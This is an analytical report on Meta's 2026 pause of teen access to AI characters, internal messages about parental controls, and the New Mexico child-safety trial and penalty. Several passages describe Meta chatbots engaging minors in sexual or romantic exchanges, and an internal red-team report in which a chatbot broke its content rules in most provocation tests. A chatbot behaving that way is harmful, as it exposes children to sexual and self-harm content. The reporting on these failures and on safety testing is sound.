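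Biedscheid heard Phase 2 without a jury, so there was no longer a risk of inflaming jurors. On 7 May Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, testified about how adults and adolescents could draw Meta's chatbots into sexualised exchanges. Biedscheid could by then use the relevant evidence from both phases to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance.

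## The pause of 23 January 2026: what Meta announced and what followed

### The controls Meta promised in October 2025

On 17 October 2025, three months before the pause, Meta promised parents more control over its chatbots. The promise came in a blog post by the executives Adam Mosseri and Alexandr Wang, a week after Meta's lawyers had told the New Mexico court that chatbots were outside the lawsuit. Parents would be able to turn off their teen's one-on-one chats with all AI characters or block particular ones. They would also get "insights", a report on the topics their teen had discussed with the characters and with the Meta AI assistant. They would not be able to turn off the assistant, which Mosseri and Wang wanted to keep available to teens for information and learning.

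Meta was still building all of this and planned to start with Instagram in early 2026, in English, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Until then, parents could see whether their teen was chatting with AI characters and could limit total time on the app to as little as 15 minutes a day.

Meta was under pressure to act. After Reuters revealed Meta's internal chatbot rules, attorneys general from 42 states and two territories warned the company and 12 others that they would use "every facet" of their authority against predatory AI, according to Quartz's *Instagram will let parents block their kids from talking to 'AI characters'*. By then, about half of teenagers were regularly using AI companions, according to Ortutay (2025), *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*.

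Earlier that week, Meta had also adopted a new standard that barred its AI chatbots from giving teenagers replies that "would feel out of place in a PG-13 movie". PG-13 is an American film rating that warns parents some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. Parents could choose a stricter setting.

Most parents know roughly what PG-13 means, but the standard is poorly suited to chatbots. Film raters judge a finished work in which nobody is talking to the viewer. A declaration of love that is harmless in a film can be harmful when a chatbot makes it to a 13-year-old. The film standard therefore gives little guidance on the romantic conversations that had alarmed people about Meta's bots. Meta addressed those conversations mainly through its separate rule on which characters teenagers could use.

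### What Meta announced

On Friday 23 January 2026, at 9:00 a.m. Pacific time, Meta announced the pause in an update to its October post rather than in a new one. Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters*, wrote that the company had disclosed it "quietly". That is a fair description of where Meta put the news, but Meta also spoke to the technology site TechCrunch. Bloomberg summarised TechCrunch's story in Diallo (2026), *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, fourteen minutes after the time on Meta's update. TechCrunch had therefore probably heard in advance, which suggests that Meta was not trying to keep the pause from being noticed.

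Meta said it was "temporarily pausing teens' access to existing AI characters globally" in all its apps. The pause applied to people who had given Meta a teen birthday and to people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta suspected of being teens "based on our age prediction technology". Teenagers would lose access "starting in the coming weeks" and get it back when "the updated experience is ready". Meta gave no date for either. A teenager could still have been chatting with a character when the jury trial opened in Santa Fe ten days after the announcement.

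The assistant stayed available to teenagers, with its default protections. Meta also said it was still working on giving parents insights into those conversations.

In the update, Meta described the replacement characters only as "an even better experience" that would come with the parental controls. It told TechCrunch that the new characters would give age-appropriate answers and stick to topics like education, sport and hobbies. But Meta had said in October that the characters available to teenagers already focused on those topics. The controls were therefore the main improvement Meta had described for teenagers who had given their real birthday.

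### Meta's reasons

Meta gave TechCrunch and The Verge different but compatible explanations. It told TechCrunch that parents had asked for more insight into their teens' conversations with AI characters and more control over them. Spokesperson Sophie Vogel told The Verge that since October Meta had started work on "a new iteration of AI characters generally", for adults as well as teens. "Rather than building the parental controls twice", she said, Meta was "pausing teen access to the current version". Both explanations appear in Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*, a repost of The Verge's article.

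Vogel's account explains why Meta delayed the controls better than it explains the pause. If Meta was about to replace the characters, building an off switch for the old ones would have been wasted work. But Meta could have delayed the controls and still let teenagers use the October set of characters in the meantime. The feedback from parents partly explains why it didn't. Meta had promised the controls for early 2026, and without a pause, teenagers would have kept chatting with the characters while their parents waited for an off switch. The pause suspended access for all teenagers, including those whose parents would not have used the switch.

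Some early press reports did not make clear how little of its October plan Meta had delivered. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) carried a correction the same day clarifying that the planned controls had not yet rolled out. The Verge also corrected its story, because Meta was still working out how to share insights about the assistant. Fox Business' *Meta to suspend teens’ access to AI characters amid safety overhaul* likewise reported that Meta had not launched the controls. The pause therefore replaced controls that Meta had promised but parents had never been able to use.

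Neither of Meta's reasons explains why it acted in late January. Oreskovic pointed to the approaching trial in New Mexico, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) pointed to the one in Los Angeles.

### What changed for three users

Before the pause, a 15-year-old who gave Meta her real birthday had not recently had access to the full range of characters, if she ever had. In the spring of 2025, 404 Media tried to open AI Studio from several accounts with under-18 birthdays and got an error message, while its adult accounts still worked. By October she could chat only with Meta's limited group of characters, and the pause removed those too.

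She kept the assistant, which had done badly when the Journal and Common Sense Media tested it with teen accounts. Meta had tightened the rules since then. It now says in *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, a help page for families, that the assistant will not engage with teens on suicide, eating disorders, or romantic or sexual conversations. If those rules work, she is much safer than she would have been in early 2025, because of the rules rather than the pause.

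Suppose a 15-year-old boy told Instagram he was 22. The pause affects him only if Meta's age prediction software identifies him as a teen. In that case, he loses the characters, as the girl did. Otherwise, he can still chat with characters that strangers have made, including the kind that turned sexual in the Journal's tests, and he gets the adult version of the assistant.

Meta was already using software to find teenagers who claimed to be adults in October, when Mosseri and Wang said the company gave suspected teens the same protections as other teens. The pause changed how Meta treated the teenagers it identified, but the announcement did not mention identifying more of them. Meta also did not say how often the software misses teenagers, so outsiders could not estimate how many the pause would fail to reach. The pause may have slightly increased that number, because teenagers who missed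 a favourite character had a new reason to open an account with a false birthday.

Meta has since acknowledged that its age detection needs work. In August 2026 it reached an agreement with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia, under which it will pay up to about $18 billion over ten years. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta promised to strengthen the technology that identifies users aged 13 to 17 "even if they give us an adult birthday". Meta also argued that app stores must supply verified ages to protect teens consistently across apps. That would suit Meta by moving much of the burden to Apple and Google, but Meta is also admitting that guessing ages from inside an app has limits.

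In January, most adults could still chat with AI characters, create new ones and publish them. Adults whom the software mistook for teenagers lost access, and Meta did not explain in the update how they could regain it. The pause also did not address user-made characters that posed as children.

The teenagers most certain to lose access were therefore the ones who already had the tamest characters. The pause still gave them some protection, because the Journal had shown in 2025 that Meta's safeguards could fail on registered teen accounts. But teenagers whose false birthdays went undetected already faced more risk than those with registered teen accounts, and the pause did not reduce it.

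### Whether teenagers have regained access

As of early October 2026, teenagers did not appear to have regained access to AI characters in any form. Meta did not seem to have announced the characters' return or the release of a teen version with parental controls.

Meta updated the October post again on 16 April 2026, changing its references to film ratings but not the text about the pause. The Motion Picture Association, the film industry's trade body, owns the PG-13 trademark and had objected to Meta's use of it. The two sides settled on 31 March, according to the association's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026). The association's chairman, Charles Rivkin, said the agreement would help ensure that parents did not "conflate the two systems". In the updated post, Meta describes its standard for AI replies as "inspired by" movie ratings for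 ages 13 and over and states that the association does not rate or endorse anything on Instagram.

The clearest evidence that the pause took effect is on Meta's help page. In the version online in late June 2026, Meta told parents, "Teens can only chat with Meta AI and not AI characters." Meta had removed the entry points to AI Studio and the option to start new chats with characters for users under 18.

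Parents have meanwhile received one of the three October controls, and only for the assistant. In April, Meta launched the topic insights for parents who supervise teen accounts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Brazil, and said other countries would follow within weeks (Meta, *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, 2026). Parents can see which topics their teen raised with the assistant in the past seven days, even when the assistant refused to answer, but they can't see the messages or replies. The teen can see the same list.

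The insights give parents little detail. Meta shows at most ten topics and lists every possible sub-topic under each, regardless of which one the teen asked about. "Relationships" covers couples, friendships, parenting and "interactions with AI". In an example on Meta's help page, a boy asks how to comfort a friend whose siblings ignore him, and his parents see "Relationships". They would see the same word if he had asked about falling in love with a chatbot. The list might help start a conversation at home, but it is a poor way to detect a problem.

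Meta also promised alerts for the most serious cases, and by July it was adding them for conversations about suicide or self-harm (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). On 5 October it began extending supervision to the separate Meta AI app, where parents can also switch a teen from the default 13+ setting to the stricter Limited Content setting (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*).

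The other two October controls, the off switch and the block list, have no effect while teenagers have no access to AI characters. The American Bazaar (2026) wrote in April that Meta's plans for them "have since shifted". The protections Meta listed in its August agreement with the attorneys general, which include a default two-hour daily limit and a block on its apps between midnight and 6 a.m., do not mention AI characters.

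It is hard to tell whether the promised new version is still coming. When Meta stopped everyone from creating or editing characters on 10 August, it said the existing ones were "being upgraded to our latest model infrastructure". The upgrade could be the new version Vogel described in January, or maintenance on a product Meta is winding down. Meta did not mention teenagers or parental controls in that notice.

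## The company documents made public on 26 January 2026

When Meta announced the pause, it was still building parental controls for its AI characters. Three days later, on 26 January, New Mexico's lawyers made public messages showing that Meta employees had asked for parental controls in early 2024 but were overruled. The state had obtained the messages through discovery. Axios reported that the state had won access to chatbot records in November. Its lawyers argued that "Meta, driven by Zuckerberg" had rejected the advice of its integrity staff, who work on safety and abuse. They said the company had "declined to impose reasonable guardrails" against sexually exploitative conversations between chatbots and children.

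Most of what is publicly known about the messages comes from Jeff Horwitz's report for Reuters, which DZRH News carried. Horwitz quoted a sentence or a phrase from each, so readers usually cannot see the surrounding text. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages or memos that the state cited, so everything in them about his views comes from other people.

### The objections of January 2024

Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not believe a product that "creates U18 romantic AI's for adults" was "advisable or defensible". "U18" means under 18, and Sinha was objecting to adults having romances with characters portrayed as minors. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed in her reply that safety staff should push to stop adults from creating such characters, because "it sexualizes minors".

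Both were giving their own opinions on a subject they were responsible for, so this exchange is some of the best evidence in the filing. It shows that Meta's senior child-safety staff thought the idea indefensible, but not what the company did with their advice. Neither of them was writing about teenagers' own conversations with chatbots. Sinha's phrase "creating and marketing a product" sounds like a comment on a plan, and Meta opened AI Studio to the American public about six months later, so the company probably had time to act on the warning.

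### Two February accounts of Zuckerberg's views

In February an employee whose name is redacted relayed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep "explicit" sexual conversations with AI companions away from "at least younger teens" and opposed letting adults interact with "U18 AIs for romance purposes". He seems to have agreed with Sinha and Davis on the second point.

This is a second-hand account, and its value depends partly on whether the employee heard Zuckerberg himself or only heard about his opinion. The limit it describes is also narrow. "At least younger teens" would protect a 13-year-old but leave open what a 17-year-old could do, and a ban on explicit talk does not cover romance.

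The other account is a meeting summary dated 20 February. According to it, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to frame its approach around "general principles of choice and non-censorship". He also wanted to "allow adults to engage in racier conversation on topics like sex".

Notes written to record a meeting are usually better evidence than a passing remark in a chat, though they are still someone else's version of what Zuckerberg said. More importantly, Horwitz did not describe the proposal. If staff had proposed keeping everyone under 18 out of romantic chats, "less restrictive" would mean Zuckerberg weakened a protection for children. If they had proposed strict limits for adults, he may only have wanted adults to talk more freely. The one specific instruction in the summary is about adults. The two February accounts can therefore both be accurate.

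The meeting summary's language about censorship does sound like Zuckerberg. In a deposition recorded in 2025 and played to the Santa Fe jury, he explained why he had lifted a temporary Instagram ban on filters that mimicked plastic surgery. He said he cared "about not cracking down on the ways that people can express themselves", according to Newswav's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg tells trial that he resisted censoring platforms*. Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that he thought safety limits made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on his chatbot directives, according to Common Dreams. The deposition and the Reuters report make the meeting summary more believable, but they provide little evidence of what he wanted for teenagers.

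### The March exchange about parental controls

The message most damaging to Zuckerberg is also the one least directly connected to him. In March 2024, one employee told another that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" but that "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision". GenAI means generative AI, the technology behind both the characters and the assistant.

The employee was relaying the AI leaders' account of Zuckerberg's decision. They may have been right, or they may have exaggerated a remark of his to end an argument with the safety staff. The quoted message gives no reason for the decision and does not indicate whether he had ruled out parental controls permanently or only for the launch. But the employee seems to have known firsthand that staff asked for an off switch and that the AI leaders refused. That matters for the case against Meta even if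 Zuckerberg had never heard of the request.

Meta promised parents an off switch 19 months later, in October 2025. The switch staff wanted in 2024 may have been broader, since turning off "GenAI" would seem to include the assistant, which Meta has never offered to let parents turn off.

The two employees also wrote that staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that would be open to users under 18. In August 2025 Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages in its written standards on romantic chats with children were erroneous. That is harder to believe if Meta staff had been building romance chatbots for minors in March 2024, because the passages would then describe something the company had planned. Horwitz did not report what the chatbots were supposed to discuss with teenagers or whether Meta released them.

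### Nick Clegg's email

Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, was Meta's head of global policy until early 2025. In an email, he worried that sexual interactions could become the main thing teenagers used the companions for. He asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash". Horwitz gave no date for the email, so its place in the sequence is unknown.

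Clegg was giving his own view, and unlike Sinha and Davis, he was writing about teenagers as users. His email also shows that the worry had spread beyond the child-safety staff to one of Meta's most senior executives. But he was predicting how teenagers would behave, and the part Horwitz quoted contains no figures, so the email is weaker evidence of actual failures than the June 2025 red-team report that came up at trial. Horwitz did not report who received the email or whether Zuckerberg was among them.

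### Three questions the coverage merged

These messages concern three different things: explicit chats with minors, romantic chats with minors, and adults' chats with characters portrayed as minors. Several news reports treated the messages as a single warning about chatbots, sex and children.

This distorted Sinha's objection the most. Creative Collaboration's *Court documents show Meta safety teams sent warnings about romantic AI conversations* (2026), a repost of a Mashable article, described him and Davis as agreeing on safeguards against sexually explicit interactions by users under 18. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Romance AI Companions Can Talk to Minors About Sex* likewise took "U18s" to mean minors talking to chatbots. Both articles turned an objection about adults and fictional minors into a warning about real teenagers. Horwitz did report that some safety staff objected to building companions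 for sexual and romantic interactions with users, so the filing may well contain warnings about teenagers, but Sinha's sentence is not one of them.

The distinction affects which safeguards would help. A parental off switch could protect a 13-year-old from both explicit and romantic conversations, but it would not stop an adult from having a romantic conversation with a character portrayed as a child. To prevent that, Meta would have to remove such characters or stop people from making them.

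According to the February message, Zuckerberg wanted to restrict explicit chats with minors, at least for younger teens. Yet the assistant still had such chats with 13-year-olds' accounts in The Wall Street Journal's 2025 tests. If Zuckerberg did order the restriction, his staff either failed to carry it out or wrote safeguards that did not work.

Much the same happened with characters portrayed as minors. Zuckerberg reportedly opposed letting adults use them for romance, but the Journal still found some that would enter sexual scenarios. After its article, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Zuckerberg to criticise Meta for loosening its rules to allow "romantic role-play" even with user-made bots portraying minors, according to MLex's *US Senators Blackburn, Blumenthal question Zuckerberg on AI chatbots* (2025). Their letter came 15 months after Sinha had warned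 against such characters.

No account of Zuckerberg's views in Horwitz's report mentions any limit on romantic chats with minors. Staff were working on romance chatbots for under-18s in March 2024, and Meta's written standards later allowed romantic conversations with children. The state's argument that Meta declined to impose guardrails is therefore strongest on romantic chats, though nothing Horwitz quoted links Zuckerberg personally to that choice.

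### The dispute over Zuckerberg's role

Stone accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture", much as Meta had done when earlier messages became readable in January 2024. He argued that even the state's selection helped Meta, because the documents "clearly show" Zuckerberg directing that explicit AIs should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create under-18 AIs for romance. On 27 January, Finviz reported, he wrote on X that the documents contradicted the Reuters headline. Reuters had reported in that headline that, according to the filing, Zuckerberg had "blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors".

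Stone had a point about the headline, because readers could easily conclude from it that Zuckerberg wanted chatbots to talk about sex with children, and the February message suggests otherwise. But letting parents turn the chatbots off is also a curb, and according to the March exchange, he rejected it. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reported both that he opposed explicit conversations with minors and that he rejected parental controls. The first claim was a little generous to him, since the February message mentions only "at least younger teens".

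Stone's summary is also firmer than its source, because it presents as a "direction" what the employee described as Zuckerberg's belief. The employee reportedly wrote that adults should not be able to *interact* with under-18 characters for romance, whereas Stone said *create*. A ban on creating such characters would still let an adult chat with one that someone else had made.

Meta, like the state, was relying on hearsay. If a redacted employee's message can show that Zuckerberg wanted protections, Meta cannot easily dismiss the March exchange for also reporting his views second-hand. Meta could fairly reply that the March account passed through one more person.

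Neither of Meta's published replies denied that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls. Stone did not address the point in the statement Reuters quoted. A Meta representative told Engadget that Instagram had for some time let parents check whether their teens were talking to AIs, and that the pause "reinforced our commitment" to the controls promised in October. Both of these claims could be true even if Zuckerberg had refused an off switch in 2024. Meta was a week from trial and may have had reasons not to argue about individual messages in the press, so its silence is not an admission, though a denial would have been the obvious answer if the account was false.

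The state also overstated its case. Its lawyers wrote as though Zuckerberg had rejected the integrity staff's recommendations in general, but he reportedly sided with the staff on characters portrayed as minors. The documents support a narrower charge, that AI leaders at Meta rejected at least one reasonable safeguard, an off switch for parents, and gave Zuckerberg's decision as the reason. The switch was a modest request because the chatbots would have stayed available to every teenager whose parents did not use it.

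Attorney General Raúl Torrez told KANW (2026) that "some of the most damning information" would come from within the company. That origin is good evidence that the documents are real, but genuine messages can still be cherry-picked. Meta was well placed to show that these messages were unrepresentative. For example, it could have described the proposal that Zuckerberg found too restrictive, which would have done much to clarify what he meant. Meta did not describe the proposal in the replies that Reuters and Engadget printed.

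Zuckerberg's personal role probably mattered more to the public than to the outcome of the case. He was no longer a defendant, and warnings from Sinha, Davis and Clegg could support the UPA claims by showing what the company knew, whatever Zuckerberg thought. In his August finding on sexualised interactions with Meta's chatbots, Judge Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court cited an expert witness rather than these emails.

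### The filing's purpose and what Meta knew beforehand

Neither Reuters nor Engadget gave the filing's title or said what the state was asking the judge to do. Its most likely purpose was to answer Meta's request to keep chatbots out of the trial. Wired's *Meta Seeks to Bar Mentions of Mental Health* (2026) reported that request on 21 or 22 January, days before the filing. To oppose it, the state would have needed to show that chatbots were relevant, and warnings from Meta's own safety staff would have been an obvious way to do that.

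Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who once defended Meta, told Wired that the chatbot request seemed "quite aggressive". He added that outsiders could hardly know whether Meta had a specific reason for it. Messages like these would have given Meta a specific reason to make the request.

Meta had known what was in the messages since it handed them over, probably no later than December 2025, when discovery ended. *Meta hit with New Mexico summary judgment motion over kids' safety* (Swift, 2025) reports that the state had begun to lay out its evidence by late November, in half a dozen motions for summary judgment. Chatbot messages may have been part of that evidence. Meta asked Biedscheid before the pause to exclude any mention of chatbots, and by then it must have expected the state to use such material in court.

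It is harder to tell whether Meta knew that the messages would come out on 26 January. Reuters described a filing made that Monday, whereas Creative Collaboration wrote that the messages were "unsealed and released". If the state had first filed them under seal, Meta would normally have received a copy and had a chance to argue for keeping them secret. The redacted name shows that somebody had prepared the documents for the public, but the state's lawyers could have done that on their own. If they filed the documents openly on Monday, Meta may have announced the pause the Friday before without knowing when the messages would come out.

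## The jury trial: what jurors heard about chatbots and what they decided

Chatbots were a small part of a long trial. Phase 1 began on 2 February 2026, probably with a week of jury selection, and opening statements followed on 9 February. By 11 March the transcript had passed 10,800 pages. Damon McCoy, the computer scientist who criticised Meta's testing, testified about chatbots on 16 February, and the press seems to have reported no other chatbot testimony from Phase 1. Nobody appears to have reported whether jurors saw the employees' messages that the state had made public in January.

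### The rest of the evidence

Most of the state's witnesses described what people had done to children through Meta's apps, or how hard children found it to stop using them. On 9 February Katherine de la Rosa Salazar, an assistant principal at an Albuquerque middle school, told jurors about a girl who stayed in the bathroom instead of going to class while someone was sexually exploiting her. Benjamin Zwiebel, a special agent in Torrez's department, testified that his unit received dozens of reports a month about sextortion, or blackmail with threats to expose intimate images of the victim, of New Mexicans on Instagram.

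Jurors also heard from Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, who testified that Meta ranks posts in its feeds by likely engagement for teenagers as well as adults. He said Meta could give more weight to safety or ask users more often what they value. McCoy had testified a few days earlier that people inside Meta regarded autoplay and endless scroll as "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users. He told the jury that the documents "demonstrate Meta was aware of some of the harmful outcomes" (Hughes, 2026, *Expert stresses Meta products' addictive nature in New Mexico trial*).

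Meta relied heavily on its executives. On 4 March jurors watched a recorded deposition in which Mark Zuckerberg rejected the claim that Facebook and Instagram are addictive (Lee, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*, 2026). He said that in 2017 Meta had stopped tying its business goals directly to time spent (The Star, *Jurors wade through evidence in Meta trial about social media risks*, 2026). That could be true without helping Meta much, because an algorithm that ranks posts by likely engagement can keep a teenager scrolling even if no manager has a target for time spent. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified that Meta believed in disclosing risks "in a consistent and rigorous way". Meta's lawyers also attacked the state's undercover investigation as shoddy.

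In her closing argument on 23 March, Linda Singer, for the state, accused Meta of choosing growth over children's safety. She said the company's undisclosed research had found that one in three teens "experienced problematic use", which she equated with addiction (Lee, 2026, *One in three teens ‘experienced problematic use’ of Meta platforms*). The share depends on how problematic use is defined. Meta staff reported in an August 2022 presentation that 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use.

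### McCoy and the red-team report

The state had hired McCoy, who teaches at New York University, to analyse Meta's internal documents. Biedscheid admitted him as an expert in social media integrity systems, the tools platforms use to control abuse. On 16 February McCoy discussed an internal Meta report dated 6 June 2025, in which the company's red team recorded how often a chatbot broke its content rules when deliberately provoked.

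It failed 66.8% of the tests on child sexual exploitation, 63.6% of those in a combined category of sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% of those on suicide and self-harm. The Wall Street Journal had published its own chatbot tests six weeks before the report, and attorney general's offices from 28 states had written to Meta about those tests ten days before it. By June, Meta's own testers were finding failures on some of the same subjects outsiders had complained about.

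In tests that Meta's staff designed to provoke failures, the company's chatbots violated content policies in up to 66.8% of cases. NYU summarised this as "up to 67% of the time", which a reader could easily take to mean that two out of three conversations with a Meta chatbot went wrong. But most people who open a chatbot want a recipe, help with homework or somebody to talk to.

As a hypothetical example, suppose teenagers send a chatbot a million messages, 200 of which touch on child sexual exploitation. If the chatbot failed on those 200 as often as it did in Meta's tests, it would give about 134 bad replies, or roughly one per 7,500 messages, compared with two in three in the tests. The true rate could be lower, since red teams often reuse attacks that have worked before and few teenagers are as practised at defeating safeguards. It could also be higher, because a teenager may talk to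 the same character for weeks, and a safeguard that works at first may fail after hundreds of messages.

Testing probably differs least from ordinary use on suicide and self-harm. A teenager who is thinking about suicide may ask much the same questions as a tester, without any wish to trick the software. The 54.8% is the lowest of McCoy's three figures, but it may be the closest to what a child in trouble would have encountered.

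The rates also depend on what Meta counted as a failure. A reply can break a content rule by encouraging self-harm or by answering a question the chatbot should have declined, and both count the same in a percentage. The combined category is even harder to interpret, because a chatbot could have done badly on hate and well on sex-related crimes, or the reverse.

Even so, these are poor results for anything meant for children. When Meta responded to the Journal in April, it pointed to people who spend hours manipulating its products. A chatbot that fails more than half of its tests on three sensitive subjects does not seem to need hours of manipulation, unless the red team used only its most elaborate attacks. These failures are a reason not to release such a chatbot to teenagers, and Meta says it did not release one to them.

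### Whether Meta had launched the product

Meta says it never launched the product in the June 2025 report, but McCoy described it in court as deployed. If the chatbot was public, Meta was offering people a product that its own staff could make fail more often than not, whereas if it was not, the red team caught those failures before any could reach teenagers.

Hughes reported that McCoy's wider criticism was that Meta had released its chatbot features and Reels, its short-video feature, without proper testing. The chatbot release dates fit that criticism. Meta released its assistant in 2023 and opened AI Studio in July 2024, so if the report covered the public version of either product, the test came at least ten months after its release.

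But companies also test new versions of products that are already public. The red team may have been examining a new model or a new kind of character that Meta then held back. In that case, Meta could truthfully say it never launched what the team tested, and McCoy could also be right that Meta's chatbots were on the market.

The press coverage shifted towards Meta's account. NYU's notice still carries the original headline of the Axios story, in which Meta "largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots", but the story is now titled *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). Editors usually have a reason for such a change, although they may have had only Meta's word for it. Meta also had a reason to be careful, because the state could easily have exposed a false statement made about an exhibit during the trial.

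The public record does not settle the conflict. A copy of the report that named the product and a list of what Meta had released by June 2025 would probably resolve it, but neither seems to be public. The jury did not have to decide the matter. In his August finding on sexualised chatbot exchanges, Biedscheid relied on another expert's testimony from May rather than on the red-team report.

Meta's claim about this one product is plausible, so the 66.8% should not be quoted as the failure rate of a chatbot teenagers were using. But the claim does not answer McCoy's broader criticism or change what the Journal had found that spring with a chatbot that was already public.

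### What the jury had to decide

On one of the two claims before them, unfair or deceptive practices, the jurors considered whether Meta had knowingly misled people about the risks on its platforms, through statements or omissions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children’s mental health and safety* reported that they examined specific statements by Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Antigone Davis, the safety chief who had objected in 2024 to adults' romances with characters portrayed as minors.

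For the omissions, the jurors worked through a checklist of things the state said Meta had failed to disclose. It included Meta's trouble keeping children under 13 off its apps, the amount of content about teen suicide, and its algorithms' role in promoting sensational or harmful posts.

The other claim was that Meta had engaged in "unconscionable", or grossly unfair, trade practices. The jurors considered whether Meta had taken unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience. A company could lose on this claim even if all its public statements were accurate. Donald Migliori, for the state, had argued in his opening statement that Meta pursued children's attention for long-term profit while knowing that predators were using its apps. Meta replied that teenagers have little money, which limits their value to advertisers. But by Meta's own account, teenagers also set trends, which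 gives a company a reason to want them even if they spend little.

(The Star counted three claims under the Unfair Practices Act, as there had been in the complaint, but the verdict covered two.)

The civil penalty of up to $5,000 per violation applies only to wilful violations. New Mexico Statutes' *§ 57-12-11 — Civil penalty* (2026) does not specify what counts as one violation when a company says something misleading to an entire state, and most of the penalty money depended on how violations were counted.

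Meta wanted one penalty for each misleading statement or unfair practice. The statute gives that some support because it penalises the use of a "method, act or practice", and publishing a blog post is one act however many people read it. The state wanted to count the young people affected. Otherwise misleading 200,000 teenagers would cost no more than misleading one, and $5,000 is a trivial sum for Meta. But under the state's method, the penalty grows with the audience even if the statement stays the same.

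The two methods gave very different limits in a later case, New Mexico's separate privacy suit against Meta. Jurors found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. At $5,000 a lie, Meta could have owed at most $130,000. The jury instead counted nearly 44 million violations, which raised the limit to more than $200 billion.

In the child-safety trial, Biedscheid instructed jurors to count one violation for each New Mexico minor who used the platform because they weren't properly warned of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been (Instruction 16). The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Appendix Chapter 25* (2022) has sample instructions for Unfair Practices Act cases, which judges can adapt.

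That number is hard to find because it covers only users who would have stayed off Instagram if they had known the risks, and neither a count of all users nor a count of victims isolates that group. It includes a boy who would have stayed away but came to no harm, and excludes a 15-year-old who would have joined whatever Meta had told her, even if a predator later found her there.

### The verdict and the chatbots

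The jury began deliberating on the afternoon of Monday 23 March and returned its verdict the next day. It found against Meta on both claims and found that Meta had acted wilfully on both.

The reported parts of the jury's paperwork do not mention chatbots. Instruction 16 refers only to "the alleged risks", and the reported checklist items concern age limits, suicide content and algorithms. The press did not list every item, so one could concern chatbots, but it would be surprising if reporters had missed it five weeks after McCoy's testimony made headlines. Press accounts of the closing arguments, when lawyers tell jurors which evidence matters most, do not mention chatbots either.

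The jury found that Meta wilfully misled people about its platforms and treated children unconscionably, though an appeal could still overturn the verdict. The verdict does not establish that Meta lied about its chatbots or that a chatbot harmed any child in New Mexico. The jurors also did not have to decide whether the product in the red-team report had ever been released to the public.

McCoy's testimony about chatbots may still have influenced the jurors. If it did, it more likely affected the unconscionability claim, because jurors who believed that Meta had given children an untested chatbot could call that grossly unfair without finding any false statement about it. It could also have persuaded a juror that Meta was careless with new products in general. The NYU Center for Cybersecurity credits McCoy, its co-director, with helping to ground the verdict in solid data. But he also testified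 about addictive design, which was much closer to what Singer argued at the end of the trial, so the credit may not be for the chatbot tests.

Chatbots also had a limited role in the case because they were recent. Singer told the jurors that Meta had failed to be honest "over the course of a decade", and Meta had no AI characters for most of that decade. The jury could have reached the same verdict on the evidence about predators, algorithms and underage users without hearing about chatbots.

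### How the jury arrived at $375 million

The state asked for more than $2 billion. Singer started from an estimated 208,700 monthly users under 18 in New Mexico, a figure the state said came from Meta, and asked for the maximum penalty for each of them on each claim. That makes 417,400 violations and about $2.09 billion. (The figure appears as 208,000 in Quartz and as 207,800 in other coverage, probably through rounding and a slip.)

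She also offered a lower figure of $1.3 billion, based on an estimate that 21% of teenage users had experienced harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026). The arithmetic is unclear, because 21% of 208,700 is about 43,800 teenagers, for whom the maximum penalty on two claims would be $438 million. To reach $1.3 billion, the state must have used a larger group of users or counted each teenager more than once.

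Kevin Huff, a lawyer for Meta, called the $2 billion "a shocking number" and said it would be several times the largest judgment in the state's history. He said Meta's lawyers had learned only that weekend that the state would ask the jury for money, and that no expert had explained the calculation. He had a point about the expert. Zachary Ward, a health and decision scientist, had given the jury Meta's user numbers in February, but those numbers don't show how many people would have stayed off Instagram had they known more. To reach its main figure, the state counted every teenage user as someone Meta's dishonesty had drawn in or kept.

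The jurors did not accept that. They settled on 37,500 violations for each claim and applied the maximum penalty to all of them, according to *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability* (Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift, 2026). The penalty was $187.5 million per claim, or $375 million for all 75,000 violations. The jurors probably had the same young people in mind for both claims, so the penalty probably covers 37,500 young people at $10,000 each, not 75,000.

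The jurors did not explain the figure of 37,500 in court. Linda Payton, a 38-year-old juror, said afterwards that they had compromised on how many teenagers Meta's platforms had affected. She favoured the maximum penalty because she thought each child was worth it. Quartz, citing the Santa Fe New Mexican, also reported that a juror described the number as the panel's estimate of how many teenagers may have been affected.

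"Affected" is a looser test than the one in Instruction 16, which required jurors to count those who used the platform because they were uninformed. Payton may have been using shorthand for the instruction, or the jurors may have departed from it. Either way, her remark is unlikely to help Meta, because courts generally don't let a losing party challenge a verdict using jurors' statements about their deliberations. Neither reported comment mentions chatbots.

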